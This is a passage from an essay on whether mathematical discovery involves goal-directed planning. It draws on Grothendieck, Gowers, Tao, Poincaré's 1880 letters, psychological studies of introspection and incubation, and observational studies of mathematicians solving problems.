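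Grothendieck worked this way on a very large scale. In 1949 André Weil had published conjectures about counting solutions to equations in finite number systems. For example, the equation x² + y² = 3 has no solutions in whole numbers, but it has some if only remainders after division by 5 matter, since 3² + 3² is 18, which leaves remainder 3. Weil conjectured that as the number system is enlarged, the number of solutions follows a pattern connected with the holes in a smooth shape defined by the same equations. He saw that a proof would be easy if topologists' methods for studying holes worked on these solutions. But the solutions seemed to be scattered points, with no holes to study.

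Grothendieck asked what those methods require of a space in general, and redefined "space" so that they would apply much more widely. He and Jean Dieudonné expanded the ideas in an 80-page paper by his collaborator Jean-Pierre Serre into about 1,000 pages. McLarty finds that by about 1958 Grothendieck had not taken one step that dealt specifically with the Weil conjectures. But his general approach had already succeeded elsewhere. In 1957 he had extended the famous Riemann–Roch theorem, and the reviewer Raoul Bott noted that the new version applied more widely and had a simpler, more natural proof.

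Pólya told solvers to test their ideas on special cases, but Grothendieck seems to have rarely done so. In her biographical article *Comme Appelé du Néant*, Jackson repeats a story in which someone asked him to consider an actual prime number and he suggested 57, which is 3 × 19. He advised people never to try to prove anything that wasn't almost obvious. Arthur Ogus, a mathematician at Berkeley, told Jackson that this advice didn't rule out ambition. The mathematician has to keep doing preparatory work until the result looks almost obvious, at which point hardly any search should be left.

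Accounts differ on how far the Weil conjectures guided this preparation. John D. Cook's *Problem solvers and theory builders* quotes the number theorist Michael Harris, who holds that everything Grothendieck built was addressed to specific old problems. The Big Questions' *The Generalist* (2014) presents the conjectures as a test of Grothendieck's philosophy that enough generality makes any hard problem easy. Grothendieck's reaction to the final proof favours the second reading. His student Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest conjecture in the early 1970s, mostly with Grothendieck's theory but with a difficult argument of his own for the final part. Someone who mainly wanted the theorem would have been delighted, but Grothendieck was disappointed that Deligne had needed that argument.

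### Solving problems and building theories

Gowers's essay is about this difference in priorities. He asks whether the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. He says most mathematicians would agree with both statements, but not equally. Those who lean toward the first are theory-builders, like Atiyah, and those who lean toward the second are problem-solvers, like Paul Erdős, who left behind an enormous number of problems and solved many others. In planning terms, the two groups differ on whether solving problems is the means and understanding the goal, or the reverse.

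Problem-solvers explore too, not only theory-builders. Gowers, defending problem-solving subjects against the charge that they lack direction, shows that problem-solvers often want something other than the answer. His main example is Ramsey's theorem. In any group of six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. More generally, let R(k) be the smallest group size that guarantees k people who all know one another or k who are all strangers.

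Erdős proved that R(k) is at least 2^(k/2) without constructing an example. The case k = 10 can be pictured as a party of 32 people, where a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. There are 64,512,240 ways to choose ten of the guests, and each group of ten has one chance in 2⁴⁴ of being all acquaintances or all strangers. The expected number of such groups is therefore about 0.000004. Since this is less than 1, at least one outcome of the coin tosses must contain no such group.

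Gowers says mathematicians value the result for a principle they learned from it, rather than for being difficult or having many applications. The principle is that when the best example of something seems likely to be evenly spread out, it is worth trying one chosen at random. Other problems that had seemed impossible then became almost trivial. He argues that principles like this, most of which nobody can state precisely, organize his subject as general theorems organize Grothendieck's.

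He had also spent many months trying to reduce the best upper bound for R(k), then roughly 4ᵏ. He admits that many mathematicians would consider this a mere puzzle. The problem mattered to him because he was convinced that known methods couldn't solve it, so a solution would almost certainly bring a major new technique. If he had learned the answer without the argument, he would have reached his stated goal but missed most of what he wanted.

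### Tao on good mathematics

Corfield (2007), in a blog post also called *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, wrote that the taste in mathematics on Terence Tao's blog differed from the one his own readers mostly admired, and thought Gowers had described the difference best. Tao himself doesn't choose between solving problems and building theories. In *What is good mathematics?*, he lists 21 things "good mathematics" could mean, including solving a major problem, finding a unifying idea, explaining a subject well and asking fruitful questions. He thinks a field can decline if it pursues only one or two of them, and that which ones it needs most depends on its state.

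His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, which concerns runs of evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. According to the theorem, any set that contains a fixed share of all the whole numbers, perhaps one in a thousand, contains such runs of any length. Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured this in 1936, partly because they hoped to learn whether the primes contain such runs. Klaus Roth proved it for runs of three. Endre Szemerédi proved it for four and then, in 1975, for every length.

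Mathematicians kept looking for new proofs of Szemerédi's theorem even though they already knew it was true. Hillel Furstenberg found a completely different proof by translating the problem into the study of systems that change over time. Gowers found another, using waves to detect patterns, and other mathematicians found a fourth using networks. Some of this work had a definite purpose, which was to get better estimates for an older theorem that had interested Erdős and Turán, because Szemerédi's argument gave none. But Furstenberg's translation also led to many new theorems, and one of Szemerédi's tools, a way of approximating any very large network by a simple model, proved useful in areas far from the original problem.

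None of the four proofs worked for the primes, which become too rare. Tao and Ben Green eventually combined ideas from several of the proofs. They also needed to enclose the primes in a larger set that behaves almost randomly, and Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had just built nearly that while studying the gaps between primes. Green and Tao then proved that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of any length.

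The question that had partly motivated Erdős and Turán was answered, but nobody in 1936 could have planned the route to the answer. Individual contributors often had clear targets, but it was much harder to foresee how their work would help one another. Tao concludes that it is difficult to predict which mathematics will lead to more, though mathematicians sometimes sense that a piece of work is "on to something". He considers following that sense at least as important as the more obvious kinds of progress.

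Tao has also described on his blog how mathematicians' approach to rigour changes as they learn. Beginners work informally, from examples and loose intuition. They then learn to define and prove everything precisely, often losing their intuition. Experienced mathematicians return to intuition, but now know the rules well enough to make an intuitive argument rigorous when they need to. This last stage fits Thurston's remark that mathematicians seldom think in formal rules. Tao's account also suggests that the feeling of being on to something is partly a trained skill.

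### Proving and digesting

For a long time, mathematicians could measure understanding fairly well by counting theorems, because it was hard to get one without the other. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) expects AI to make it easier to have one without the other. He starts with the simplest aim, solving as many open problems as possible, but finds that mathematicians also want someone to check each solution and explain it clearly, and the community to absorb it. Finally, they want it to become part of the standard theory, often with a better proof. Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable.

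He worries that proofs will accumulate faster than people can digest them. Rewarding only the first stage is likely to produce a lot of it at the expense of the other stages. He suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, use "smell" to mean the impression experienced mathematicians form of an argument before they check its steps. In a good argument, the reader can see which parts are routine, which are new and where the difficulty lies. A system trained only to be formally correct could produce "odorless" proofs. Readers would learn very little from them, even though they pass every test.

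A proof can be much shorter if it reuses intermediate results instead of repeating the arguments for them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measures how much of this possible compression proofs achieve. The figure is 73% for the main library of Lean proofs, which people have built up over years, and 31% for the AI-written proofs in the study. Among proofs that use no automation, the gap narrows to 86% against 55%. Compression is only one sign that someone has digested an argument, but a computer can measure it.

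AI systems now produce proofs that nobody yet understands, so theorems don't have to follow from human understanding. This limits Thurston's view but doesn't refute it, because understanding may still be how people get to theorems, and it may be what they want even when a machine supplies the proof. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) notes that it isn't clear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

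Tao's stages also leave out the part of research that Atiyah described. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that the stages cover what happens once someone has a claim to prove. Thurston had similarly complained that the popular model didn't explain where questions come from.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

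Avigad proposes that understanding a piece of mathematics means having certain abilities. A teacher asked what it means to say that a student understands complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve, the arguments they can follow and the theorems they can use correctly. Avigad leaves aside how a brain or a computer produces these abilities, so the same account can apply to students, research communities and AI systems.

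This lets others check whether someone understands. Someone who has only memorized the algebraic proof about sums of two squares can repeat it, but someone who understands the proof with Gaussian integers should also be able to find both ways of writing 65, adapt the argument to a² + 2b², and be wary of assuming that it works for three squares. It fails there because 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares, but their product, 15, isn't.

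The account also helps explain historical cases. Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function, an infinite sum connected with the primes, to complex numbers. In 1896 Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin used this extension to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out. Number theorists say Riemann's work made the proof possible, which for Avigad means that it gave later mathematicians abilities they had lacked. A definition can therefore be a major advance before anyone has proved the theorem it leads to.

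### Whether understanding is a goal

One objection is that mathematicians who explore because they want to understand are pursuing a goal just as much as those looking for a proof. Atiyah partly conceded this when he said that he had never started with a particular goal, "except the goal of understanding mathematics".

Avigad's account strengthens the objection. He describes mathematical reasoning as moving through a series of states of knowledge toward a goal, with understanding guiding the choice among a huge number of possible actions at each point. This is very close to the planning model. He also quotes Poincaré, who held that most people don't feel they have understood a proof until they see why its steps come in that order. In Poincaré's view, readers aren't satisfied while the steps seem to come from caprice rather than from a mind "constantly conscious of the end to be attained".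 Understanding a proof in this sense means seeing a plan in it, though the person who discovered the proof may not have followed that plan.

A defender of exploration can reply that "understand these spaces better" is too vague to be a goal in the planning model's sense. A planner must be able to tell whether a predicted outcome is a success, or at least score it. While Thurston was getting to know hyperbolic spaces, he couldn't have listed the abilities he would end up with, because he would have needed the new concepts to describe them. Nor could he have listed the differences between his current understanding and one that nobody had yet reached, to measure how far he had to go, the way someone solving x² + 6x = 7 can see that x appears twice and needs to appear only once.

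This reply works for Atiyah and for Thurston's early years, but less well for Grothendieck, who knew a good deal about what he was looking for. Weil's strategy required a new way of measuring holes that would satisfy certain standard theorems. Serre had a promising candidate in the mid-1950s, but could tell it wasn't the right one because it couldn't give an adequate version of one of those theorems. Serre and Grothendieck were therefore looking for a theory whose requirements they could already state, much as Gowers's solver leaves a blank and works out what has to fill it.

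The reply also depends on the false assumption that all goal-directed behaviour starts with a clear goal. People often notice when they have come to understand something better. A mathematician could therefore make a lot of progress by keeping whatever makes the subject clearer and dropping whatever doesn't, without ever picturing the end result. This would be hill climbing, with a feeling of clarity as the score, and it would require very little lookahead.

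Even so, a mathematician has to decide which part of the subject to try to clarify, and most choices would lead nowhere. Nicholas Katz, a mathematician at Princeton, told Jackson that Grothendieck's approach produces sterile generalities when less gifted people use it, but that Grothendieck "somehow knew what general things to think about". Katz's remark fits two explanations. Grothendieck may have been predicting what each line of work would reveal, which would be planning with an unusually vague goal. Or he may have predicted nothing and followed a taste for certain kinds of question, trained by years of success.

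## How far first-person accounts can be trusted

Grothendieck himself might not have known which explanation was right. People can usually say what they were working on and what they hoped to prove, but experiments show that they are often wrong about why an idea came to them. Most of what we know about how Poincaré, Littlewood, Atiyah and Thurston worked comes from their own descriptions, so it matters which parts they were in a position to know.

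### What people know about their own thinking

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence on how accurately people explain their own behavior in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own experiments, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

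They also discuss a 1931 experiment that is closer to mathematics. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together using objects such as poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. Most people soon found an easy way, such as lengthening one cord, and Maier then told them to find another. He was waiting for them to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked across the room and casually set one of the cords in motion. People typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

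When Maier asked people how they had thought of the solution, they tended to say that it had just dawned on them. One of them, a psychology professor, described images of monkeys swinging from trees and said the idea had appeared complete. Fewer than a third mentioned the helpful hint, a moving cord, even when Maier pressed them. Before giving that hint, Maier showed some people one he knew to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

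The professor's report is much like Poincaré's story of the omnibus. The professor was probably right about what came into his mind and when, but he missed the cause, which anyone watching could have seen.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who say why they did something are mostly applying a general theory about what would make a person do it. Outsiders who know only the situation tend to make the same guesses. But Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about what they were attending to, what they felt and what they planned. So Poincaré could know that he was trying to prove that his functions couldn't exist, but he has no special authority when he says that nothing had prepared him for an idea, because that is a claim about what caused it.

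K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on what the psychologist asks, and when. Someone solving a problem can say aloud what they are attending to with very little interpretation. If they have to explain afterwards why they did something, they must reconstruct it, and many of the failures Nisbett and Wilson collected were of this kind. The two sides don't disagree much about Poincaré, since both would put little trust in explanations given decades later.

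Talking might change how people think. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 comparisons, with almost 3,500 participants, and found that people who simply thought aloud did about as well as people who worked in silence. People who had to explain their thoughts did better, so explaining had changed what they were doing. Puzzles that people solve by sudden insight may be an exception, because some experiments, but not all, have found that talking makes them harder.

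A more serious limit of thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon acknowledge, is that people can report only what reaches their attention. An expert who recognizes a good move instantly can name the move but has no intermediate thoughts to report. If mathematicians choose what to try next by trained judgement, as Azerbayev suggests, thinking aloud will record their choices without showing how they made them.

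### Poincaré's story and his papers from 1880

Poincaré gave his lecture 28 years after the events it describes. Walter (2017), in *Henri Poincaré's life, science, and life in science*, calls his account a staple of the literature on introspection and "self-fashioning". It is one of the few such accounts that historians can check against documents from the time. Poincaré sent his prize essay to the Academy on 28 May 1880 and wrote to Fuchs the next day. *Lazarus Fuchs* (Nabonnand and colleagues, 2024) includes the letters, with notes. The three supplements to the essay have been in print since 1997 as *Trois suppléments sur les fonctions fuchsiennes*.

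The functions came from differential equations, each with a few singular points where its coefficients become infinite. An equation with three singular points, one of them at infinity, leads to a tiling by triangles, and more singular points lead to tiles with more sides. Gray (2012), in *Poincaré and the idea of a group*, dates the episodes by what Poincaré could and couldn't yet do.

| Episode in the lecture | Probable date in 1880 | What Poincaré wrote at the time |
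|---|---|---|
| Sleepless night | Between 29 May and 19 June | 12 June: asks Fuchs if he may name the functions after him |
| Search for the two series | By 19 June | 19 June: can write the function as one series divided by another |
| Omnibus at Coutances | Before 28 June, perhaps 12–19 June | 28 June: explains the link with non-Euclidean geometry |
| Walk on the cliff | August | 30 July: can still handle only triangles; September: describes tiles with more sides |

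The order agrees with Poincaré's lecture. He recalled there that the first functions he found came from the hypergeometric series, whose equation has exactly three singular points. This important detail also fits what he told Fuchs on 19 June, that he knew nothing about equations with more than three.

Poincaré's claims about what led to his ideas hold up less well. He said that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared the way for the idea at Coutances. But Gray finds much of the material for it in the essay Poincaré had already submitted. The essay described a net of curved-sided triangles inside a circle and a simple transformation that straightens their sides. Gray thinks Poincaré realized on the omnibus that the straightened net was a picture of the non-Euclidean plane the geometer Eugenio Beltrami had already described. If so, Poincaré recognized something he had already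 drawn, which could happen in a moment without weeks of unconscious combination.

The idea on the cliff was also closer to Poincaré's aims than his lecture suggests. He said he had turned to arithmetic and noticed a connection he hadn't suspected. But he had been stuck on triangles since June, and on 30 July he wrote to Fuchs that he hoped to solve a much larger class of equations. He then used arithmetic to go beyond triangles, so the idea helped with a problem he had faced all summer, even though he was working on something else when it came. The lecture also makes the arithmetic sound like a change of subject. But according to Nabonnand and colleagues, he had submitted a note on the same kind of arithmetic for the Academy's meeting on 7 June, so he was already working on both subjects around the time of the first discoveries.

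Poincaré also remembered finding the two series without difficulty before he left for Coutances. But in the supplement of 28 June, he introduces what he calls Fuchsian series and admits they haven't given him the results he expected, though he is still convinced they will be useful. These may not be the series he meant in the lecture, but the work that June was less smooth than he made it sound.

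The date of Poincaré's geological excursion to Coutances is uncertain. Gray prefers the week after 12 June because an earlier trip would mean that the first two breakthroughs came in quick succession, which isn't quite the impression the lecture gives. But on 12 June Poincaré apologized to Fuchs for answering late, explaining that he had been away from Caen, and the editors of the letters know of no source that explains his absence. If he was on the excursion, the breakthroughs did come in quick succession, and he spent less time away from the problem than the lecture suggests.

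Poincaré's account is reliable about what he discovered and in what order, but less so about what led to the discoveries. We have only his word that the ideas came suddenly, since his letters to Fuchs don't mention the sleepless night after coffee, the omnibus or the walk on the cliff.

### Sudden ideas that failed

Even accurate memories can mislead if people remember some events and forget others. In *A Phenomenological Approach to the Intuitive Aspect of Mathematical Practice*, Van-Quynh (2015) asked professional mathematicians how they make discoveries. One compared research to drawing arrows between facts, in no special order, until a chain connects what is known to the goal. The mathematician remembers the last arrow and tells colleagues about it, even if it wasn't the most important. This may be why Poincaré's idea at Mont-Valérien, which supplied the one missing part, stands out in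 his story.

People also have more reason to talk about ideas that worked. In 1902 and 1904 the psychologists Édouard Claparède and Théodore Flournoy published a questionnaire of about 30 questions for mathematicians. According to *Mathematicians on Creativity*, a book of quotations that grew out of Liljedahl's research, Hadamard's main complaints were that it didn't ask about the reasons for failures and that no eminent mathematician had replied. He thought the lack of eminent respondents made the omission worse, because only "first-rate men would dare to speak of" their failures. He revised the questionnaire and gave it to distinguished friends, but his version didn't explicitly ask about failure either.

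Hadamard described some failures of his own, but most were good results he had missed, not sudden ideas that turned out to be wrong. Liljedahl's questions were also about discoveries, not failures. Even so, one mathematician who replied said that many of the ideas that came to him in the shower or in his sleep "turn out not to work very well".

Suppose a mathematician has 200 sudden ideas and 200 that come from deliberate work, and later tells colleagues about the most memorable ones.

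| | Sudden ideas | Deliberate ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 200 |
| Worked | 20 | 40 |
| True success rate | 10% | 20% |
| Successes the mathematician talks about | 15 | 10 |
| Failures the mathematician talks about | 5 | 10 |
| Success rate in the stories | 75% | 50% |

Sudden ideas are half as likely to work as deliberate ones, but they look much more reliable in the mathematician's stories, even though nothing in the stories is false. They also account for 15 of the 25 successes in the stories, but only 20 of the 60 that really happened.

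Hadamard insisted on eminent respondents, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 equally talented mathematicians each pursue five sudden ideas, and each idea has one chance in ten of working. About nine of the 1,000 will succeed at least three times. If those nine win the prizes and a researcher surveys only prizewinners, all nine can truthfully report that most of their sudden ideas worked. Real prizewinners are presumably better than other mathematicians at judging ideas, but a survey of successes can't show how much better.

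Some of the mathematicians who answered Van-Quynh said they always trusted their intuition, though all of them wanted a proof before they were fully convinced. Their confidence isn't evidence that their intuitions are usually right. To find out how often the intuitions are right, and whether they improve with experience as Byrnes's idea implies, researchers would need to record every hunch before anyone knew whether it was correct.

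Psychologists have come closer to checking first-person accounts by using short puzzles. Salvi and colleagues (2016) asked people after each answer whether it had come suddenly or by working through steps. The sudden answers were right more often. This suggests that a feeling of insight is some evidence that an answer is right, at least for puzzles that people can solve in seconds. But people working step by step may guess as time runs out, which could explain some of the difference.

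Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) asked physicists and professional writers to report their most creative idea each day, which left them much less time to forget. About a fifth of the ideas had come while the person was doing something else and thinking about something unrelated. These ideas were no better overall than ideas that came during work, but they were more likely to get the person past an obstacle. Time away from work therefore seems to produce useful ideas, but far fewer than one might expect from the famous stories.

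### Does a break help?

Experiments on incubation use a simpler comparison. Two groups spend the same total time on a problem, but one takes a break in the middle. If that group does better, the break helped.

Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod's *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (2009) combined 117 studies of whether taking a break from a problem helps people solve it. On average, people who had a break did better by about 0.29 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If one person from each group is picked at random, the one who had the break does better about 58% of the time.

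Breaks helped most on tasks that require many different ideas, such as listing uses for a brick, and less on puzzles with one correct answer. They also helped more after longer preparation, as Poincaré and Hadamard would have expected. A demanding task during the break reduced the benefit. For word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than resting.

In most of these studies the preparation and the break each lasted minutes, whereas Littlewood worked for two months before his idea on the mountain. The effect could be much larger or absent over months, and nobody has run the experiment on research mathematicians. The studies support Hadamard's claim that breaks can help, but they don't show that unconscious work is the reason.

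### What might happen during a break

Rest is the simplest explanation, and it involves no hidden thinking. But it doesn't explain why, in the word puzzles, an easy task helped more than resting did.

A break may also help people forget a wrong approach. Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship (1991) gave people word puzzles, some with misleading clues, and found that breaks mainly helped those who had seen the misleading clues. This explanation does not require unconscious thinking either, since the solver finds the answer after the break by ordinary conscious work.

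Neither explanation fits the results of Gilhooly and colleagues (2012), who told one group about the brick task and then interrupted them before they could start. That group had not yet grown tired or tried a wrong approach, but they still did better than people who had their break partway through.

The researchers found no sign that people in that group thought about bricks during the interruption, since the group did as well on the interrupting task as people who had no brick task waiting. But mathematicians often do think about their work during breaks. In *Mathematicians on Creativity*, Atiyah recommends walking and gardening as relaxation, then adds that "you actually do mathematics meanwhile". His wife complained that she knew he was thinking about mathematics when he walked. Elwyn Berlekamp, who had spent weeks trying to prove that a certain game is computationally hard, got most of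 the insight in church during a long sermon he had stopped listening to. Some famous illuminations may have followed conscious thoughts, possibly including planning, that the mathematician soon forgot.

A chance cue can also supply the missing idea, as Maier's moving cord did. Moss, Kotovsky and Cagan (2007) left people with unsolved word puzzles and then slipped some of the answers into a different task. When they returned to the puzzles, the hidden answers helped them even if they hadn't noticed the connection. An unsolved problem apparently makes people more sensitive to anything relevant to it. They have to keep a goal in mind and recognize what they need when they come across it, but they don't have to predict where any step would lead. Liljedahl's respondent Mark benefited from chance encounters in the same way.

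The remaining explanation is unconscious work on the problem itself. The best evidence for it may be a sleep study by Sanders and colleagues (2019). People tried several puzzles in the evening, each with its own background sound. While they slept, the researchers replayed the sounds of some of the unsolved puzzles. In the morning, people solved 32% of those puzzles and 21% of the other unsolved ones. They retried both sets after the same night's sleep, so general rest can't explain the difference.

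The sounds may only have strengthened people's memory of the puzzles, so even this isn't evidence of hidden planning. Unconscious work could also mean that activity spreads from one idea to related ones until two of them meet, like Poincaré's atoms. That process would need neither a goal nor a prediction. Unconscious work would count as consequentialist planning only if it involved looking ahead.

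The experiments closest to testing whether people plan proofs unconsciously are about choices. Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006) gave people 12 facts about each of four cars. People who then spent a few minutes on a distracting task chose the best car more often than people who spent the time thinking about the cars. The researchers concluded that the unconscious mind is better at weighing many considerations at once. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with 399 people and found no such advantage. Their review of earlier studies suggested that the positive results came from samples that were too small. Comparing cars is also easier than following a chain of mathematical steps, so there is little experimental support for the idea that people plan proofs unconsciously, though nobody has ruled it out.

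### What testimony can settle

Mathematicians' accounts are good evidence that certain activities take place. Pólya, Poincaré, Sriraman's interviewees and Thurston worked in different fields and periods, and between them they describe working backward, trying examples, putting a problem aside and getting to know a subject before they had a theorem to prove. A person can notice doing any of these things. The accounts are also fairly good evidence of the order in which things happened, as the dates of Poincaré's letters confirm. It is reasonable to believe Thurston when he says he studied hyperbolic spaces for years before making his conjecture.

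Testimony about aims is useful too, especially when someone states an aim before reaching it. In July 1880 Poincaré told Fuchs which equations he hoped to solve. In March 1881 he wrote again to say he could now solve every second-order equation whose coefficients are ratios of polynomials. Nabonnand and colleagues also cite a witness to his ambition to solve at least an important class of linear differential equations. These letters show, independently of his 1908 recollections, that he had a goal and made progress toward it. Atiyah is probably also right that he seldom started with a particular theorem in mind, since people generally know what they are trying to do.

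But accounts like these can't show whether an unnoticed process involved looking ahead. Suppose the same idea occurs to two mathematicians. The first has unconsciously tried several lines of argument and rejected those that wouldn't lead to the theorem, while the second has unconsciously recognized a pattern associated with past success. Both will say that the idea came to them. Yudkowsky could be right about the first and Ngo about the second, but neither mathematician would know which process had produced the idea.

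## What mathematicians do when they are observed

Watching mathematicians work avoids some of the problems of relying on their memories, and what researchers see doesn't always match what mathematicians say. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes a study in which Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians as they judged whether proofs were valid. The mathematicians spent more time than the students checking whether each line followed from the one before. Inglis and Alcock also looked for signs that readers look over the argument as a whole, and found none in either group. They stressed that mathematicians don't judge proofs the way they believe they do.

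It is easier to record people reading a proof than finding one. Studies of people looking for proofs have mostly used problems that take minutes or hours, and only a few of the records come from actual mathematical research.

### Imagining an approach before trying it

The clearest sign of lookahead comes from a 2005 study by Marilyn Carlson and Irene Bloom, which Savic (2015) summarizes in *On Similarities and Differences Between Proving and Problem Solving*. Carlson and Bloom gave four problems to eight research mathematicians and four doctoral students, and stayed in the room while they worked and talked. In one problem, a square sheet of paper with an area of 3 square inches is white on the front and black on the back. Someone folds one corner along the diagonal until the visible area is half white and half black, and the task is to find how far the corner is from the fold.

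The folded corner is a black right-angled triangle. If its two equal sides have length x, its area is x²/2. It also covers x²/2 of the white paper, so the white area still showing is 3 − x². Setting x²/2 equal to 3 − x² gives x² = 2, which puts the corner 1 inch from the fold.

Carlson and Bloom divided the work into orienting, planning, executing and checking. The mathematicians usually went through the last three several times on one problem. While planning, they often went through a shorter loop in which they proposed an approach, imagined how it would play out and judged whether it would work before carrying it out. In the paper problem, a solver could guess that the fold runs along the other diagonal, picture the corner landing on the opposite one, and reject the guess because no white would show.

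This is lookahead in the full sense. The mathematicians often asked themselves questions such as "Will this take me to where I want to go?", which is nearly the definition of consequentialist planning. But they sometimes went through the loop silently, and then the researchers had to infer it. The researchers also didn't count how many steps ahead anyone imagined. And the participants had a set problem that they couldn't put aside for a day, so they had little to do except plan and try.

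### Noticing that an approach isn't working

Schoenfeld (1992), in *Learning to think mathematically*, describes more than a hundred videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. He drew each attempt as a timeline showing when the students were reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing or verifying. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck to it whatever happened. One pair did this for the full 20 minutes and, when asked afterwards, couldn't say how the approach would have helped.

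Schoenfeld contrasts the students with a mathematician who spent more than half his time making sense of a difficult problem. He could readily recall fewer of the relevant facts than most of the students. He had plenty of ideas that might have wasted his time, but he kept commenting on how the work was going and dropped whatever wasn't helping. At one point he remarked that he needed only one particular technique to finish, and then used it. Schoenfeld thinks the contrast is fairly typical of students and experts, though he shows the timeline of only one mathematician.

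He also taught students to work more like the mathematician. While they solved problems in small groups, he went around asking what they were doing, why they were doing it, and "What will you do with the outcome when you obtain it?" At first they had no answer. By the end of the term they were discussing the answers to these questions before he arrived. Fewer than 20% of attempts followed the old pattern, and the students solved more problems.

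These results support part of what Yudkowsky and Soares should expect, since being able to say what a step is for was associated with success. But much of the improvement came from noticing failure, which doesn't require foresight. After the course, one pair began with an unfounded assumption and gave it up within a few minutes. They then spent eight and a half minutes on complicated calculations before starting again and soon finding a solution. They gave up the first two approaches after trying them and checking, without having predicted where either would lead.

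Planning may also be less orderly than the standard models suggest. Schoenfeld cites a 1979 study by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, who gave people a map of an imaginary town and more errands than they could fit into a day. When a decision about one errand revealed an opportunity or an obstacle elsewhere, people turned to that, and sometimes they replaced the whole plan. They didn't settle the overall plan before working out the details. The Hayes-Roths called this opportunistic planning. It still involves goals and predictions, but an observer would often see the planner jump from one part of the plan to another.

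### Getting stuck on a theorem

Savic recorded mathematicians with nobody else in the room. He gave nine mathematicians and five graduate students notes on algebra with 13 theorems to prove, and pens that captured what they wrote and said. They could take as long as they liked. Most had little trouble until they reached the theorem that a commutative semigroup with no proper ideals is a group. Six of the nine mathematicians got stuck on it, and only two of the students tried it.

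A semigroup is a set whose members can be multiplied, with (ab)c always equal to a(bc). In a commutative semigroup, ab also equals ba. An ideal is a part of the set that contains the product of any of its members with any member of the whole set. For example, the even numbers are an ideal in the positive whole numbers, because an even number times any whole number is even. An ideal is proper if it isn't the whole set. A group is a semigroup with an identity, a member that leaves every member unchanged when multiplied with it, as the number 1 does. Each member of a group also has an inverse, and multiplying the two gives the identity.

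In the usual proof, s is any member of the set S, and sS is the set of products of s with everything in S. Because sS is an ideal, it must be all of S. It therefore contains s, so s = se for some e. Any other member t is also in sS, so t = su for some u. Then te = (se)u = su = t, so e is the identity. Since e is in sS too, s has an inverse.

Savic gives a detailed account of one topologist, whom he calls Dr. G. Dr. G copied out the theorem at 7:02 in the morning and two minutes later stopped for breakfast and a walk. At 8:07 he said he had thought about it "on a cold walk in the fog", and started to write. He took a member g of S, saw that gS had to be all of S, and concluded that g had an inverse. He began the equation gg⁻¹ = … but had nothing to put on the right, because he hadn't shown that S had an identity. After 32 seconds he crossed everything out, noted that he needed an identity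 first, and asked himself why having no proper ideals should force one to exist.

His idea from the walk was the right one, but he hadn't followed it far enough to see the gap until he wrote it out. Savic observes that some of the mathematicians tried ideas early to see where they might lead, which makes sense when a failed attempt takes only two minutes. Dr. G's next move was much like means-ends analysis, in that he set himself the new goal of finding an identity.

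Over the next few hours, Dr. G dealt with being stuck by going on to the next theorem and a later question, looking up a definition again, and considering whether he could build a counterexample. A graduate student, L, spent 41 minutes on the theorem, including breaks, and kept the same main idea for most of that time, correcting details as he went. Both checked their work, but Dr. G used his failures to find out what the theorem depended on.

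Savic's evidence for planning is weakest in how he sorted everything the mathematicians did into Carlson and Bloom's phases. He counted every break as planning, including Dr. G's breakfast, because participants almost always came back with something to try. Dr. G also once wondered aloud whether a certain set had to be a group, was silent for 13 seconds, and said "Well no". Savic labelled the silence "imagining", but Dr. G could equally have been waiting for a counterexample to occur to him. Savic suggests adding incubation as a separate phase, which may or may not include conscious work.

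### At the blackboard

Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, made a much more detailed record and used it to look for signs that an insight was coming. They filmed six mathematicians, three men and three women, working alone at blackboards in their own departments. The mathematicians were finishing their doctorates, and the researchers encouraged them to talk as they worked, according to an earlier paper from the same project, *Mathematical insights as novel connections* (Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues, 2022). Each mathematician tried two problems from the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest so hard that the median score is usually 0 or 1 out of 120. The 12 sessions lasted just over four hours in total.

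One problem was to show that among any 12 numbers between 1 and 12, some three are the sides of an acute triangle, one whose angles are all less than 90°. Three numbers are the sides of an acute triangle when the squares of the two smaller ones add up to more than the square of the largest. So if no three of the 12 numbers work, and their squares are listed in increasing order, each square from the third on is at least the sum of the two before it. The first two squares are more than 1, so the third is more than 2, the fourth more than 3, then 5, 8 and so on, until the twelfth is more than 144. This is impossible, because the numbers are all below 12 and so their squares are below 144.

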